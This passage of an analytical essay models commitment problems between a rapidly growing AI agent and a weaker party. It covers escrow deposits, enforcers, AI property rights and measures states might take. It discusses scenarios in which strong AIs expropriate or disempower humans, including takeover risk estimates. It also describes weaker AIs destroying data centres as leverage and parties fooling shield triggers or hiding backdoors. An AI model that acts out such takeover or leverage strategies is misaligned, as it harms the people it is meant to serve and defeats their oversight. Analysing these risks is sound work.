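A can also put property in escrow as a deposit, which an independent party holds and returns only if A has met the agreed conditions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers escrow as a way for the United States to reassure rivals who fear that its AI will let it dominate them. The deposit can hold A to the 34/66 contract only if losing it would cost A at least 4.4. A deposit worth about 1.94 would be enough to prevent B's attack if B took all of today's income and the two then renegotiated. Unlike with an early payment, A loses little by making a deposit if it keeps its word, but it needs to own something that valuable apart from the income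 in dispute.

One of the three difficulties Patell and Guest see is that an owner that gets its property back on a fixed date can wait until then and attack the next day. Their best answer is to leave computer chips indefinitely in a country that the owner doesn't control, while the owner keeps using them remotely. This suits AI agents well, because A could run on machines that it can't physically defend. B could seize them, which would both punish A and weaken it.

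The size of the deposit is harder to get right. A sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a party that powerful AI has made far richer. If A's growth also made the whole stream ten times larger, breaking the contract would bring A 44, and a deposit of 4.4 would no longer restrain it. Patell and Guest mention historical artifacts as property that would stay scarce, but the threat of losing them would only restrain an owner who cares about them. Increasing the deposit as A grows is more promising, provided A has to pay each instalment before it is strong enough to refuse.

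The remaining problem is that a party strong enough to break the deal may also be strong enough to take its deposit back. The holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack on B, which would force A to attack B and the holder at once. An outside army that enforces the contract has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength, and B has 70 units. A's chance of beating B reaches 0.7 when A has about 163 units. For A to prefer the 34/66 contract to fighting both B and the enforcer, the enforcer needs about 151 units, more than twice what B has. If A's strength then doubles, the enforcer needs about 372.

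An enforcer must therefore keep growing for as long as A does, and an enforcer that strong could rob both agents. Forethought notes that control of a world police force would be worth fighting over, but thinks the problem might be much smaller if AI systems ran the force and the rival powers had designed those systems together. A and B would then have to do most of the work of building a joint successor, including the search for backdoors. They would keep their own goals, though, and the enforcer would need only a narrow one, such as "oppose whoever breaks this contract", which is easier to state and check than a weighted sum of everything they value.

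### Needing the system of contracts

Some writers hope that strong agents will keep contracts without such mechanisms, because they depend on the system that contracts and property make possible. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein argue that under present law humans and advanced AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering the other. The law treats AI systems as property, so they have little to lose by rebelling. Salib said in episode 44 of the AXRP podcast (2025) that how AIs treat people will depend significantly on how people treat them. He and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both, and either side would lose future trades if it turned to violence.

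Modest trade would be enough in the worked example. Suppose trade earns each agent an extra 0.05 in every period of peace, worth 2 in total, and war would end it for good. A can still secure only 11.2 by fighting, so B's best result from waiting rises from 9.36 to 11.36, slightly more than it can get by attacking.

The trade has to continue after A has grown more powerful, but by then B may have nothing to sell. A reader of *ai rights for human safety*, a LessWrong post on the article, asked whether AIs would soon own everything. One of the article's authors replied that much depends on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. Even if B is worse than A at every task, a comparative advantage could make B worth hiring for the tasks where its disadvantage is smallest. But if A can copy itself cheaply, it may have little need to hire B.

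Guive Assadi, who works at an AI company, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that strong AIs would leave human property alone because, if expropriation became normal, everyone would fear being next. This argument doesn't rely on B's labour. In episode 48 of AXRP, he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about a trillion dollars. They have the votes to change the constitution and the strength to win a war, but a seizure would make people elsewhere stop trusting that their own property was safe, and they would work and invest less. When the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917, he says, industrial output fell by 80 percent.

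He imagines several grades of AI, with humans at the bottom. If the strongest AIs robbed the humans, the weaker AIs would expect the same treatment once newer models made them useless too. They might refuse to work, demand higher wages, or destroy their own data centres rather than surrender them. The strongest AIs could then lose more than they had stolen. A would gain 0.22 per period for ever by breaking the 34/66 contract, so other agents' distrust would have to reduce its payoff by at least that much to deter it.

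Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, doubted that the others would draw this lesson. He argued that strong AIs could rob only those who produce nothing, so useful AIs might feel safe. Assadi answered that any AI might become useless one day, so none should want that rule. Filan also worried that a single violation could set off a chain reaction. He suggested a 0.5 percent chance that any given AI would try it. If 200 AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 percent. Assadi replied that the others might police the violator, but that again requires a coalition stronger than A.

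The most serious objection is that the strong agents might suddenly become much better at coordinating. The fear of being next protects the weak only if the strong can't reliably exempt one another. If the strong agents learned to read each other's code or make unbreakable promises, and the weak couldn't take part, the strong could agree to take everything from the weak and never from one another. None of them would then have to fear the precedent. Filan and Assadi agreed that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. Filan thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already reached the last big improvement in coordination.

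Assadi answered that there may be no further jump, or that humans may be able to upgrade themselves to join it. Some useful AIs would also be left behind, he said, and they would have reason to defend the old rules. He added that a large gap in sophistication doesn't by itself lead to expropriation. Amazon, for example, doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, even though the man couldn't follow how Amazon works. But a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller, which makes the example less reassuring. The answer about AIs left behind is better, but it works only while the strong still need those AIs.

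Assadi mentioned merging as one of the jumps people discuss and said he couldn't see the point of it. The argument about A and B gives a reason to merge, which is that merged agents no longer need to trust each other's promises. Strong agents that merged would have less use for a property system that also protects outsiders, which is why Dai warned people not to count on laws that AIs maintain for one another.

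In the interview, Assadi conceded that property rights are not much of a solution if one AI rises quickly and can do everything it needs by itself, because it could then take everyone else's property. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent with his proposal, and perhaps twice that without it. A fits his description of that AI, so the norm could help B only in an economy with many other agents, and only as long as A needs them.

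### What states might do about advanced AI

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, as a rising party that may gain overwhelming power, could persuade rivals that it would not use that power against their survival. They identify two obstacles. The power shift can make any penalty for breaking a promise seem small compared with the gains. A state's intentions can also change, because new people take office and because power changes the people who hold it.

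Public promises work by attaching a penalty to breaking one's word. In Patell and Guest's model, this reassures a rival only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance, and they doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary in a way that benefited the country. Wasting money to show good faith works even less well. In the worked example, war is worth 4.8 to A and the contract is worth 6.8, so an honest A gains 2 by avoiding an attack. An A that plans to demand more once it is strong values its plan at 12.88, so it gains 8.08. The dishonest A would therefore be willing to waste any amount that an honest A would, and the waste can't show the rival which kind of A it faces.

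They have more hope for measures that remove the option of attacking. One is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. Suppose A's growth raised its chance of winning to 0.7 if B attacked, but left it at 0.3 if A attacked. Seizing B's share would still be worth only 4.8 to A, so a 34/66 division would hold if each agent already controlled its own share. If A instead had to send B a payment each period, it could stop paying and shelter behind its shields.

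Shields also have to make up most of A's arsenal, and B must be able to check that A hasn't built other weapons. Each side would want a trigger that it secretly knew how to fool. Patell and Guest think simpler limits, such as a missile that disables itself outside a permitted area, would be harder to deceive, because the weapon only has to detect its location. They also propose a switch that cuts power to the owner's main military data centres if the owner strikes first. They cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent in form, because a complaint of serious violation would automatically bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

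Patell and Guest also discuss AI systems that would refuse to help their own government attack or to help build a successor without the same restriction. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse this reliably, and a restriction that survives every upgrade could also prevent people from correcting a mistake. For A and B, this would be close to a small merger, since each agent would have to permanently limit what it does for its own goal. It would be easier to negotiate than a full merger because the agents wouldn't have to agree on how much weight each goal gets, but B would still have to verify the restriction in every later version of A.

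Partial measures may be enough if B is uncertain. Patell and Guest note that rivals may doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it. In the example of hidden growth, B attacked only if it put the chance of A's growth above about one third. If B starts at 40 percent, a deposit and some inspections could be enough to prevent an attack. They would help much less if B started at 90 percent.

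Even an enforceable contract can fail when its wording no longer fits the world. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, Cullen O'Keefe's report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, looks for legal tools that would let agreements keep their drafters' intent through radical technological change. A larger change gives the parties more reason to settle things beforehand, but they also know less about what they are settling. A and B would meet this problem when they wrote a limit on A's growth. If they counted chips, a better algorithm would let A grow without breaching the limit. If they limited "strength" instead, someone would have to measure it, and A would gain from influencing whoever did.
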